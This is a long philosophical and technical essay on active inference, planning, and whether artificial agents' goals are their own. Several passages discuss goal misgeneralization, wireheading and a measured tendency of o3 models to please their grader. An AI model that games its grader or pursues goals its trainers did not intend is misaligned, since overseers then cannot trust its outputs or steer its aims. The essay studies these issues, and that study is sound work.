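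Assuming success can make an agent too optimistic. Suppose a faulty door means that a left turn leads to the cheese only half the time and otherwise to an empty arm worth 0. Left is now worth 2 on average, less than the carrots. But the probability of success is 1 with the cheese and 0.02 with the empty arm, so it averages 0.51 for left, compared with 0.37 for right. The rat would go left 58% of the time, because in assuming that it succeeded, it also infers that the door worked. Similarly, buying a lottery ticket is a poor choice even though someone who became rich overnight may well have bought one.

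Levine's correction lets the assumption of success change the agent's actions but not its beliefs about how the world responds to them. The rat then treats left as worth 2 and chooses it 27% of the time. Nuijten and colleagues tested agents that had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the squares around them. Agents that assumed success without a correction managed this in 4% of 100 attempts, while agents with a correction of this kind managed it in 89%.

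### Scoring plans by expected free energy

Active inference is the theory that agents act to bring about the observations they are built to expect. It grew out of work by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. An animal that expects a certain body temperature, for example, might shiver when it senses a lower one.

An active inference agent has a generative model, which is a world model that also predicts what the agent will observe in each state. It also has a preference distribution, which assigns high probabilities to the observations the agent is supposed to seek. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) describes two quantities that the agent minimizes. Free energy measures how badly the agent's model fits what it has observed so far, and expected free energy scores possible actions using its preferences.

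van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, give a formula for expected free energy that amounts to this:

G(π) = − E[ ln C(o) ] − E[ D( q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π) ) ]

- G(π) is the expected free energy of a plan π, which is a fixed sequence of actions. Lower is better.
- E means the average over the observations o that the agent predicts it will make if it follows the plan.
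- C(o) is the probability of o under the preference distribution, and ln is the natural logarithm. The first average is the preference term.
- q(s | π) is what the agent believes about the states s it will encounter under the plan, and q(s | o, π) is what it would believe after also observing o.
- D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second belief has moved from the first. It is 0 if the observation changes nothing. The second average is the information term.

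The agent chooses each plan with a probability proportional to exp(−G(π)), takes the plan's first action and then calculates again. This is decision-time planning.

A rat in a T-shaped maze illustrates how the two terms work. The good arm gives the rat cheese 90% of the time and a mild shock otherwise, and the bad arm does the reverse. The rat doesn't know which arm is which. Each arm delivers cheese or a shock only once, and the rat can't leave an arm after entering it. The rat has two moves, and it can use the first to check a cue that reveals the good arm.

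Suppose the preference distribution makes cheese ten times as probable as finding nothing, and finding nothing ten times as probable as a shock. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so relative to finding nothing, cheese adds 2.3 to the preference term and a shock subtracts 2.3. Before the rat checks the cue, each arm is as likely to give it cheese as a shock, so the preference term is 0 for every plan.

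The information term is larger for the cue than for entering an arm. The cue would move the rat's belief from 50% to 100%, a change of ln 2, or 0.69. Entering an arm would move it only to 90%, a change of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37.

| Plan | Preference term | Information term | G | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the cue, then go left | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 29% |
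| Check the cue, then go right | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 29% |
| Go left and stay | 0 | 0.37 | −0.37 | 21% |
| Go right and stay | 0 | 0.37 | −0.37 | 21% |

The rat checks the cue first 58% of the time. If the cue points left, there is nothing more to learn, and only preferences matter. The preference term is then 0.9 × 2.3 − 0.1 × 2.3 = 1.84 for going left and −1.84 for going right, so the rat goes left 98% of the time.

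### What the information term adds

Without the information term, all four plans would have tied. Nuijten and colleagues found a similar effect in their own T-maze, where they ran each kind of agent 200 times. Agents with information terms always checked the cue and reached the correct arm. Two kinds of agent without these terms never checked the cue, and reached the correct arm in 48% and 52% of runs.

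However, an agent can have a reason to check the cue even if it doesn't value information for its own sake. If the rat compares the plan "check the cue, then go where it points" with a guess, the preference term is 1.84 for the plan and 0 for the guess. A reward-maximizing planner would therefore also check, as long as it worked out in advance how it would respond to each thing it might see, which the agents that never checked didn't do.

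*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also compares active inference with reward maximization in a T-maze, but its reward-maximizing agent looks only one move ahead. Agents can change arms, and they win or lose $1,000 for each step they spend in one. Checking the cue first guarantees $1,000, while guessing brings either $2,000 or nothing, which averages the same. According to the paper, the active inference agent checks because it is averse to risk, and a reward maximizer would also check if its rewards were changed slightly, for example by counting the loss as $1,001. But in the formula above, a gain and a loss of equal size cancel out, so an active inference agent would also need preferences that weighed the loss more heavily.

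The information term makes a clearer difference when the information has no immediate use. A rat that already knew where the cheese was might still spend a move looking behind a curtain, whereas a planner whose only goal was the cheese would not. This could waste time, but it could also give the rat a map it needs later, as exploring did for Tolman's rats. Other reinforcement learning agents often get a separate bonus for exploring, like the one in Dyna-Q+. In the task with the key and the door, the information term made no difference to the success rate, probably because the agents found both objects while moving around.

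### When it agrees with reward maximization

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, proved when the two approaches lead to the same choices. They turn rewards into preferences with the same kind of formula that Levine uses:

C(s) ∝ exp(β R(s))

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", R(s) is the reward in state s, and β controls how strongly the agent favors rewarding states. As β grows without limit, the plan with the lowest expected free energy is also one with the highest expected reward. If several plans tie, the agent chooses one that commits it least to a particular future. When the agent can't observe the state directly, it also favors plans that will make its observations informative.

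The proof assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the world and infers its current state exactly. Even then, the standard form of active inference is guaranteed to choose the best action only when it plans a single step ahead, because it scores fixed sequences of actions. Suppose a left turn takes the rat at random to one of two junctions, with cheese in the left arm of one and in the right arm of the other. A rat that looks around before its second turn will always get the cheese, worth 4. But "left, then left" and "left, then right" each lead to the cheese only half the time, so each is worth 2 on average. A rat that scores these fixed plans therefore goes right at the start for carrots worth 3.

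A recursive version called sophisticated inference fixes this by scoring each action on the assumption that the agent will choose well afterward. Da Costa and colleagues proved that it finds the best actions over any finite number of steps, under the same assumptions. Nuijten and colleagues ran agents 200 times in a maze where moves could go wrong at random. Agents that scored fixed plans reached the best goal in 61% of runs, compared with 94% for sophisticated inference and 100% for the team's own method, which also lets later actions depend on where the agent ends up.

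So an active inference agent is a model-based agent whose rewards are log probabilities and which also seeks information. Whether it would pass the devaluation test depends on what its preferences are about. If the preference distribution includes cheese, lowering its probability there changes the agent's next choice. But designers often treat reward as an observation and make it the one the agent prefers. Such an agent could fail the test for the same reason as MuZero.

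### Habits as prior probabilities

Active inference can also include habits. van Oostrum and colleagues describe a habit term E(π), which represents how usual a plan is for the agent:

P(π) ∝ E(π) × exp(−G(π))

Suppose the cue in the T-maze points left, but the rat has gone right so often that its habit gives right a prior probability of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. Expected free energy favors left by about 40 to 1, so the rat goes right 71% of the time. If the shock became much worse, the expected free energy (G) would change but the habit prior (E) would not, because E, like the habits in Miller and colleagues' theory, contains no information about outcomes.

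Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues (2025) used this idea to study mental effort in *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task*. One definition they tested was that effort is the divergence D between the agent's choice probabilities and those it would have from habit alone. In the T-maze example, effort is about 0.73 when the rat's habit favors right, but only 0.01 when it favors left just as strongly.

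Garrido-Pérez and colleagues' model combines active inference with a standard account of reaction times, in which people take longer to choose between options with similar scores. They fitted it to data from 23 people who played a version of the two-step task. It described the great majority of them better than a mixture of cached values and planning did. An earlier study found that active inference did better than such a mixture on two of four datasets and about as well on the other two.

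The model correctly predicted reaction times for the second choice in each trial but not for the first. Garrido-Pérez and colleagues think the design of the task probably explains the failure. But the model includes habits only in the first choice, so its success with the second supports the idea that close decisions take longer without supporting the claim that overriding a habit takes effort.

### Goals as intended states

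An agent guided by preferences over observations may not be able to plan far ahead, because it would have to score a huge number of long plans. In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023), Friston and colleagues instead mark certain hidden states in the agent's model as intended endpoints. The agent works backward from an endpoint to find which states can lead to it, and penalizes actions that make no progress. In the cheese maze, it would start at the cheese, identify the junction before it and then the left turn that leads there. It could rule out the right side of the maze without scoring any plans that went that way.

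The method requires a precisely specified goal and accurate knowledge of what each action leads to. Friston and his colleagues argue that the first requirement is reasonable, because someone can't form an intention without a fairly definite outcome in mind. They call planning with expected free energy "sentient" behavior and planning toward an endpoint "intentional" behavior. These are technical labels for ways of choosing actions, so describing an agent's behavior as "sentient" in this sense is not evidence that the agent feels anything.

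An intended state specifies where the agent is heading, but not why that state is worth reaching. If the cheese started making the rat sick, the rat would still work backward from the cheese until something removed it from the set of intended states. For the goal to behave like a rat's desire for food, the agent would also need a way to revise its intentions when an outcome loses its value.

### Is a preferred prediction a desire?

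The most famous objection to predictive theories of motivation is the dark-room problem. If animals try to avoid surprise, they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing unexpected would happen. Friston, Christopher Thornton and the philosopher Andy Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on what a creature expects. An animal that expects food and company would find an empty room surprising.

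In the T-maze example, finding nothing has a preferred probability of 0.09, so each step in an empty room adds 2.4 to the expected free energy. A step that is certain to bring cheese adds only 0.1. The rat also has nothing left to learn in the empty room, so it leaves if it knows of a way to get cheese.

This is a good reply to the charge that active inference agents would starve in the dark. But the rat leaves because its preference distribution favors cheese, and the formula doesn't explain why the distribution favors cheese. In *What Do Predictive Coders Want?* (2018), the philosopher Colin Klein argues that the problem is still serious because proposed solutions either fail to fit the evidence or demand too much computation. He thinks the free energy principle, the general theory behind active inference, might avoid the problem, but only as a highly idealized model that isn't literally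 true of real creatures.

Another objection is that wanting something differs from believing it will happen. A belief should change when the world contradicts it, but an unsatisfied desire gives someone a reason to change the world. A student can be sure of failing an exam and still want to pass. Daniel Yon, Cecilia Heyes and Clare Press raise this objection in *Beliefs and Desires in the Predictive Brain* (2020), arguing that reducing the mismatch between expectation and reality is not enough to explain important parts of behavior.

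Active inference can describe the student only because it uses two distributions. Its generative model gives failing a high probability, while its preference distribution gives passing a high probability. Van Oostrum and colleagues point out that the two are distinct. They also respond differently to experience. If a rat received a shock on 50 runs in a row, its generative model should come to predict shocks. If its preference distribution learned in the same way, the rat would come to seek shocks.

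Defenders can reply that some predictions don't have to give way to evidence. On Friston's account of movement, people raise an arm because the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes make the prediction true. The prediction is false at first, but the brain maintains it until the arm has moved. In *Beyond Desire?* (2020), Clark argues that predictive theories can still accommodate desires in this way, as predictions with a distinctive role in producing action.

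This reply shows that a desire could take the form of a prediction, but it keeps the distinction the critics wanted. A prediction that the agent protects from evidence and acts to make true functions as a desire. It would also meet Heyes and Dickinson's requirement that a desire for an outcome combine with beliefs to produce an action. So the critics are right that active inference still needs desire. It offers a common mathematical language for beliefs and desires, which makes it possible to weigh learning something against getting something.

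### Where the preferences come from

Natural selection could explain an animal's most basic preferences, as it explains the inborn reinforcers of Dennett's Skinnerian creatures. The rest must come from experience, as in incentive learning. Da Costa and colleagues allow for an agent that learns its preferences, but if the learning rule simply made an agent prefer whatever it observed often, a rat that was often shocked would come to seek shocks.

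In most artificial agents, the designer supplies the preferences. Nuijten and colleagues, for instance, programmed their T-maze agent to prefer ending up in the rewarded arm and chose a number for the strength of that preference. The designer still chooses these preferences even if they are called predictions, though whether an agent can make such goals its own is a separate question.

In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa and colleagues think that writing an agent's goals explicitly into its model makes its behavior safer and easier to explain. They contrast this with adjusting rewards by hand until the agent behaves well, which is difficult and can have unexpected results in complex environments. But rewards and log preferences are interchangeable, so a designer who doesn't know how large to make the penalty for a shock won't know how improbable to make the shock either.

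Keeping preferences separate from predictions makes it easier to see whether an agent did something harmful because it preferred the result or because it failed to predict it. This works best in small mazes, where the designer has named every state and observation. If the agent has learned its own states from images, the designer has to find out which of them represents cheese before giving the agent a preference for cheese.

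## Does planning make an agent's goals its own?

Designers choose the goals of most artificial planners, and natural selection similarly gave rats a need for food that they did not choose. Yet it would be odd to say that a rat looking for cheese is pursuing someone else's goal. Planning may or may not be what makes a goal an agent's own. The answer depends partly on where the agent stores its goal, because that determines who can change it.

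### Where a planner keeps its goal

An agent's goal most often comes from a reward function. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) explain in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* that designers usually fix both the reward and the description of the state in advance. A chess program might receive the positions of the pieces, whose turn it is and whether the king has moved, with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A programmer can change a PETS agent's goal by rewriting its reward function, but MuZero needs more training because it learns to predict its rewards.

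In goal-conditioned learning, the agent receives a target state as an input, alongside its observations. It practices with many targets and gets a reward of 1 whenever it reaches the current one. It learns a value Q(s, a, g) for taking action a in state s when the target is g. At the start of the cheese maze, the values would be:

| | Target is cheese | Target is carrots |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 1 | 0 |
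| Turn right | 0 | 1 |

If an experimenter changes the target from cheese to carrots, this agent turns right immediately. It only looks up a different cached value, so an agent can switch goals without planning. But this agent depends on something else to set its target. If cheese started to make it ill, it would still go left until the target changed.

People often set their own goals. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) defines a goal as a representation of a future state that an agent is motivated to bring about, and proposes that people choose goals much as they choose actions, by comparing values. Someone might decide to become a doctor because they expect a good salary, or because they see other people doing it. The chosen goal then changes what counts as a reward, so two runners with different goals can finish a marathon in the same time and only one be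 pleased. In one experiment that Molinaro and Collins review, people picked one of two equally distant targets and set off toward it. When a disruption left them closer to the other target, they typically kept to their original plan.

A language-model agent's goal can be written in text. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of university teaching slides, describes the standard example, a simulated town called Smallville with 25 characters. At each step, software gathers a character's biography, goals and relevant memories into a prompt, and a language model responds with what the character should do next. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited others, collected their suggestions and coordinated the event. Editing the text of the goal changes what the character plans, but it does not remove tendencies that training has put into the model's weights, such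 as the tendency to please a grader, which Højmark and colleagues measured.

| Where the goal is | Can it change without retraining? |
|---|---|
| A reward function the planner can consult | Yes, a programmer can rewrite it |
| Rewards the planner has learned to predict | No |
| A target state given as input | Yes, if the new target is similar to ones from training |
| A target the agent selects | Yes, but the agent may still use the same standard to select the next one |
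| Text in a prompt | Yes, but tendencies from training remain |

### Acting for reasons

Unlike a Q-learner, a planning agent searches forward in a model to choose its actions. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that artificial reinforcement learners are agents in a minimal sense, and that those which search forward in this way can act for reasons. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, reports the argument for the second claim. A model-based system chooses by representing what its actions lead to and how valuable the results are, so it acts on facts that count in favor of its actions, given its goals.

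If the rat in the maze wants cheese, the fact that cheese lies to the left is a reason to go left. A planner can act on that fact, whereas a Q-learner has only a cached value for turning left.

Dung replies that this is only goal-directed control, which he already counts under one of his five dimensions of agency. The other four are autonomy, long-term planning, the ability to affect the world without help, and acting for reasons. He thinks a reason has to belong to the whole agent. When someone reaches for a cup, the brain may calculate the results of possible arm movements, but the person can't become aware of those calculations or reflect on them. If predicting outcomes were enough, these calculations would be among the person's reasons.

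On Dung's account, two conditions are together sufficient for an agent to act for reasons. The first is that it has beliefs, which it can combine with different goals and revise in light of evidence. He thinks some current or near-future model-based systems might have such beliefs. The second is that it can recognize its reasons as reasons, and endorse or reject them after reflection. He leaves open whether an agent could own its reasons in some simpler way, so his account does not rule out that a planner without reflection could do so.

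The arm example is also less damaging to Butlin's view than it first seems. The calculations that guide an arm serve a larger agent with their own reasons for wanting the cup, whereas a simple planner is not part of a larger mind. Its search determines what the whole system does, so no other reasons could be the real reasons for its behavior.

Still, the phrase "given its goals" limits what Butlin's argument can establish, because searching ahead connects actions to a goal without showing whose goal it is. The planner has a reason to go left only because its reward function favors cheese. If a programmer changed the function to favor carrots, the planner would have an equally good reason to go right.

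### Does success at long tasks require wanting?

Some AI safety researchers think that an agent that plans over long periods will also want things. Suppose an agent has to organize a conference, but the venue floods, the main speaker cancels and the budget shrinks. If the agent took up a new goal after each setback, it would never finish. To succeed, it has to keep pursuing the same goal and find new ways to reach it. The researchers use "wanting" to describe this behavior, without implying that the agent has feelings. They add that the goal need not be the one the agent's trainers intended.

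Critics reply that the argument uses "want" in two senses. A system may give excellent advice on how to achieve a goal, and equally good advice on how to achieve the opposite if someone asks for that instead. It adapts to obstacles, but its user sets its goal. A chess program also plans many moves ahead and counters its opponent's moves, but it does nothing to stop someone from tipping over the board.

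The defenders' best answer is that nobody can write a complete plan in advance for a large and unpredictable world, so the reasoning that deals with obstacles has to continue throughout the task. But the system could do this by repeatedly prompting a language model with the same question, "What should happen next?" The model might not have a lasting aim, even though the whole system, including the software that keeps prompting it, persistently pursues one. Which of the two wants the conference to succeed then depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent.

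Language-model agents already finish long tasks with goals that their users supply and can replace. This suggests the researchers are right about what happens during a task, since an agent that did not keep its goal would fail. It does not support the idea that an agent must start with a goal of its own or keep one afterward. People's goals can be temporary too, and someone may work hard to win a board game but stop caring about it when the game ends.

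### What could make a goal an agent's own?

One possible condition for a goal to be an agent's own is that the agent represents outcomes separately from their value, since it can hardly have an outcome as its goal without representing it. A traditional chess program, whose programmers wrote its rules and scoring, clearly meets this condition. It identifies checkmate by the rules and scores it separately. If the programmers reversed all the scores, the program would play to lose from its next search. But because someone else can replace the goal of winning so easily, it would be strange to call it the program's own.

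Amir and colleagues question whether minds separate facts from worth at all. They draw on Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who thought that people group things by the purpose they serve. Various objects count as cups because a thirsty person can drink from them. Someone walking to a park can treat every route as the same until they decide to buy coffee on the way. The routes that pass the café then become a separate group. On this account, a hungry rat and a thirsty rat divide the same maze differently.

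If they are right, it is not a flaw that MuZero's hidden states can leave out whatever doesn't affect reward. But the rat in their example regroups its experiences when it becomes thirsty, whereas MuZero would need further training to do the same. An agent's goal has to be able to guide it differently when the worth of an outcome changes, whether or not the agent stores facts and worth separately.

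Another possible condition is that the agent acquired the goal by learning. The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that learning is necessary for action of any kind. For example, a bird that pecks at red pellets and finds them tasty comes to peck whenever it sees them. An internal state that indicates red pellets now causes the pecking, and does so because it indicates them. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change color in high summer, also responds to an internal indicator, but it did not learn to, so Dretske did not count the color change as an action.

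Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, thinks this requirement is too weak. AlexNet, a program that sorts images into 1,000 categories, learned to give the label "panda" in response to an internal pattern that indicates pandas, but it isn't pursuing anything. He also requires the learning to take account of how an output affects later inputs and, through them, later reward. Q-learning and model-based learning both meet this condition.

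Surprisingly, a Q-learner has goals in Butlin's sense, but a planner that learned nothing and uses a model supplied by its programmer does not. A program that had only learned to copy a Q-learner's choices would also lack goals, even if the two behaved identically. An agent that stops learning after training keeps its goals, because its history still explains what it does. Butlin points out that he is not describing what it takes to have a goal in mind, or to act in a goal-directed way rather than out of habit.

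His condition therefore works better for identifying agents than for deciding which goals are their own. MuZero learned how to win at Go, but its designers had already chosen to reward winning. Dung comes closer to addressing ownership when he says that a highly autonomous system can develop new goals its designer did not intentionally give it. He gives the example of cats, which acquire new preferences over their lives.

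People can also acquire a goal by learning and still reject it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people make a desire their own by wanting it to move them to act. An addict may crave a drug but want the craving not to affect what they do. On this view, the craving is not fully the addict's own, however much they plan how to get the drug.

Neither a chess program nor MuZero can evaluate its own goal. A language-model agent can write that it endorses its goal, but it may be imitating the many people in its training text who endorse theirs. The characters in Smallville periodically reflected on their memories but not on their goals. A more informative test would let an agent edit its stored goals. Experimenters could then check whether it acts on the edited goals and whether it makes similar edits when they reword the prompt.

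The last condition concerns an agent's upkeep. *Desire homuncularism*, a talk abstract, develops a suggestion from Dennett's late work that real minds are made of parts that themselves care in simpler ways. It compares a company with a volunteer club. A company that replaces an employee still seeks profit, but a club's goals come from its members and shift when members join or leave. A falsified spreadsheet could make the company's goal seem satisfied, while fooling the club would require deceiving each member about something different. Living bodies are more like the club because their parts work to keep themselves and one another going. AlphaGo, an earlier Go program from DeepMind, has no such parts, and nothing happens to it if it loses.

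This may explain why people readily say that a rat cares about food and a Go program doesn't care about winning. But a hunger striker pursues a goal that damages their own body, and few goals are more clearly a person's own. Bodily upkeep might be necessary for a creature to care about anything, but we can't use it to identify which goals are the creature's own.

| Condition | Traditional chess program | MuZero | Rat | Language-model agent |
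|---|---|---|---|---|
| Represents outcomes apart from their worth | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes, when it isn't acting out of habit | It can do so in text |
| Acquired the goal by learning | No | Learned to predict and pursue a reward its designers chose | Learned to want particular foods, but not to need food | Some tendencies, but not a goal in its prompt |
| Can revise or endorse the goal | No | No | Revises it through experience, but probably can't endorse it | It can in words, with uncertain effect on its actions |
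| The goal serves its upkeep | No | No | Often | Usually not |

The rat does best of the four, even though it probably can't reflect on its goals. A language-model agent may do better than the rat only at reflection. Planning doesn't separate the four, because each can look ahead in some way or might be able to.

### When a designer chose the goal

The objection that an artificial agent's goals belong to whoever built it, whether or not it meets these conditions, would also threaten animals and people, as Sripada shows in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*. Every reinforcement learner needs a reward function before it can learn, and either a designer or biology has to provide it. If the function gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes, an agent that knows where its actions lead and makes no mistakes will never choose the grapes. Learning cannot correct the function,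 because the function is the standard by which the agent learns. A further reward function for choosing between reward functions would also have to be provided.

Sripada concludes that reinforcement learners can't truly be morally responsible for what they do, including people, if people are reinforcement learners. Even if he is right, owning a goal may require less than being morally responsible for an action. Parents' love for their children is their own, even though they did not choose to be creatures that love their children and many could not stop if they tried.

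His own account of attachment also allows for goals that no one selected. Someone who enjoys time with his father and friends and admires athletic skill may become devoted to the Detroit Lions, a football team. His biology made these things rewarding, but his experiences led him to the team. Natural selection and a designer can both set the starting point from which an agent acquires more specific goals.

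A designer has intentions, and sometimes those intentions explain everything a machine does. To deal with such cases, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini propose in *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* that something lacks mental states if another being's beliefs and desires about its behavior explain each thing it does. This condition rules out a marionette, because every movement depends on what the puppeteer wants it to do, but it does not rule out a language-model agent, because the designers did not foresee its particular outputs.

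This is a better test than asking who supplied the reward function. A robot that follows a route its programmer planned is close to a marionette. MuZero's designers wanted it to win, but they did not know which moves it would make and could not have found many of them themselves. Their intentions explain why it tries to win, much as natural selection explains why a rat looks for food.

A designer can also replace a machine's goal later, but experimenters can do something similar to animals, as Robinson and Berridge did when they gave rats a sudden need for salt. The effect depends on what else the agent wants. Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that agents need ways to keep their goals from undermining one another. At a buffet, he holds back from gorging himself because his friends would think less of him. If someone secretly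 doubled his appetite, it would still have to compete with his concern for their opinion. A planner with only one goal would have no other goal to conflict with a rewritten reward function.

### When a learned goal departs from the reward

An agent can also end up with a goal that its designer did not intend. In goal misgeneralization, an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. In a well-known example published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues used a model-free method to train an agent to reach a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully but often ran past the coin to the far right.

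The reward had been correct throughout. But in training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" had always led to the same behavior, so both earned the same reward. The same thing could happen in the cheese maze if the cheese were always on the left.

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* argues that a planner that learns from reward is usually trying to do something other than maximize it. The essay describes such an agent as two parts, a planner with desires and a simple demon that edits them. If the planner gives an event a desirability of 10 but the event brings a reward of −5, the demon lowers the desirability of whatever the planner was thinking about at the time. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it may lower the wrong one.

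It also stops making changes once the planner predicts reward well. A child learns that candy brings pleasure, and years later learns that certain brain signals accompany the same pleasure. By then the thought of candy already predicts the reward, so no prediction error remains to make the signals desirable, and the grown child still wants candy. Contraception is a similar case on a larger scale. Natural selection favored people whose desires led them to have children. It gave people a desire for sex, among other things, but they sometimes use contraception to avoid having children.

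If Butlin's account of goals is right, an agent that departs from the reward is making a mistake, not acquiring a goal of its own. The history of reward sets the standard for the agent's actions, so an agent that runs past the coin has failed by its own standard. On the demon account, the agent wants whatever its planner now finds desirable, so if that is the end of the level, the agent has succeeded.

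Experiments can at least show whether the agent has a different goal or only a false belief. If it is aiming for the coin and expects to find it at the end, showing it that the coin is elsewhere should change its route. If it sees the coin but keeps to its route, experimenters could block that route. An agent that finds another way to the end probably has the end as its goal, while one that pushes against the barrier may only have a habit of moving right.

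Even then, the departure would not make the goal the agent's own. A faulty thermostat that overheats a house departs from what its designer wanted, but that does not mean it wants a hot house. A child who grows up to share a parent's love of music has turned out as the parent hoped, and the love of music still belongs to the child. If ownership depended on departure, better training would also take ownership away. But if the trainers had moved the coin around from the start, the agent would have learned to pursue it, and it is hard to see why that goal would be any less its own.

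### Do language agents have desires?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that many popular theories of mind imply that language agents have beliefs and desires. Their main example is the characters in Smallville. Each character stores sentences about the world and about its goals, and these combine to produce its actions, much as beliefs and desires do in theories that treat them as internal representations. The character is also disposed to act to promote its goals, and an observer can make sense of its actions by treating it as rational. Anyone who denies that the character has desires therefore has to explain what it lacks.

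*Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* sets out Butlin's answer. He accepts that these characters are agents and that they represent their goals explicitly, which brings them a step closer to desire than agents whose goals are only implicit in a reward signal. But he thinks desire requires more than a represented goal that leads to action. Quinn's man who turns on every radio he finds has a state like that, but it gives him no reason to turn them on.

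Butlin proposes two further conditions. First, the process that selects actions must have the function of finding ones that promote the agent's goals. Language models first learn to predict text, and a model could continue a story about someone planning a party without working out how to make a party happen. Whether training has also given a model the function of reasoning toward a goal is an empirical question. Second, the agent must acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together. People's desires develop under a common system of reward, and when two desires conflict, the frustration gives the person a reason to change one. The designers of Smallville supplied its agents' goals, which did not develop in this way.

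Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can reply that a character's goals do fit together, because the character works out how smaller tasks serve larger ones. This makes the goals unlike a compulsion. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire*, another talk abstract, discusses theories that separate genuine desires from compulsions. It reports that the two that best match people's judgments both allow that AI systems, if they can have desires at all, can have genuine ones.

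Butlin may also have described how human desires usually develop, rather than what every desire needs. Suppose someone wakes from an operation with a sudden love of opera, buys tickets and rearranges the week to attend. This person would seem to want to go to the opera, even though the desire did not develop in the usual way. But the new love would immediately start to compete with the person's other concerns, whereas the party planner's goal has little to compete with. If someone deleted the line about the party, the character would plan something else, and nothing in the software would lead it to miss its old goal.

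So Butlin has the better case about goals that exist only in a prompt. Goals that a model acquires in training can more easily meet his conditions. The o3 models' tendency to please their grader, for instance, developed under a common reward across many tasks. No one wrote this goal in a prompt, and a user can't remove it by editing one. That makes it a better candidate for a desire than the goal of throwing a Valentine's Day party, although it is unclear whether such models revise it when it conflicts with their other goals.

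The evidence on whether language models have stable goals is still mixed. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, conclude that the models have robust internal representations of the world. They find it less clear whether the models' outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals. Behavior in games suggests that the outputs might be stable enough, but in Zhou and Ackerman's study, models did not work harder for outcomes they consistently preferred.

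Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, whether researchers watch what a system does or look for goals inside it. Their argument is a good reason to be cautious about any single score of goal-directedness, but experiments can still rule out particular claims about what an agent wants. For example, if a character loses all interest in a party when someone deletes one sentence, it did not have a lasting desire for the party.
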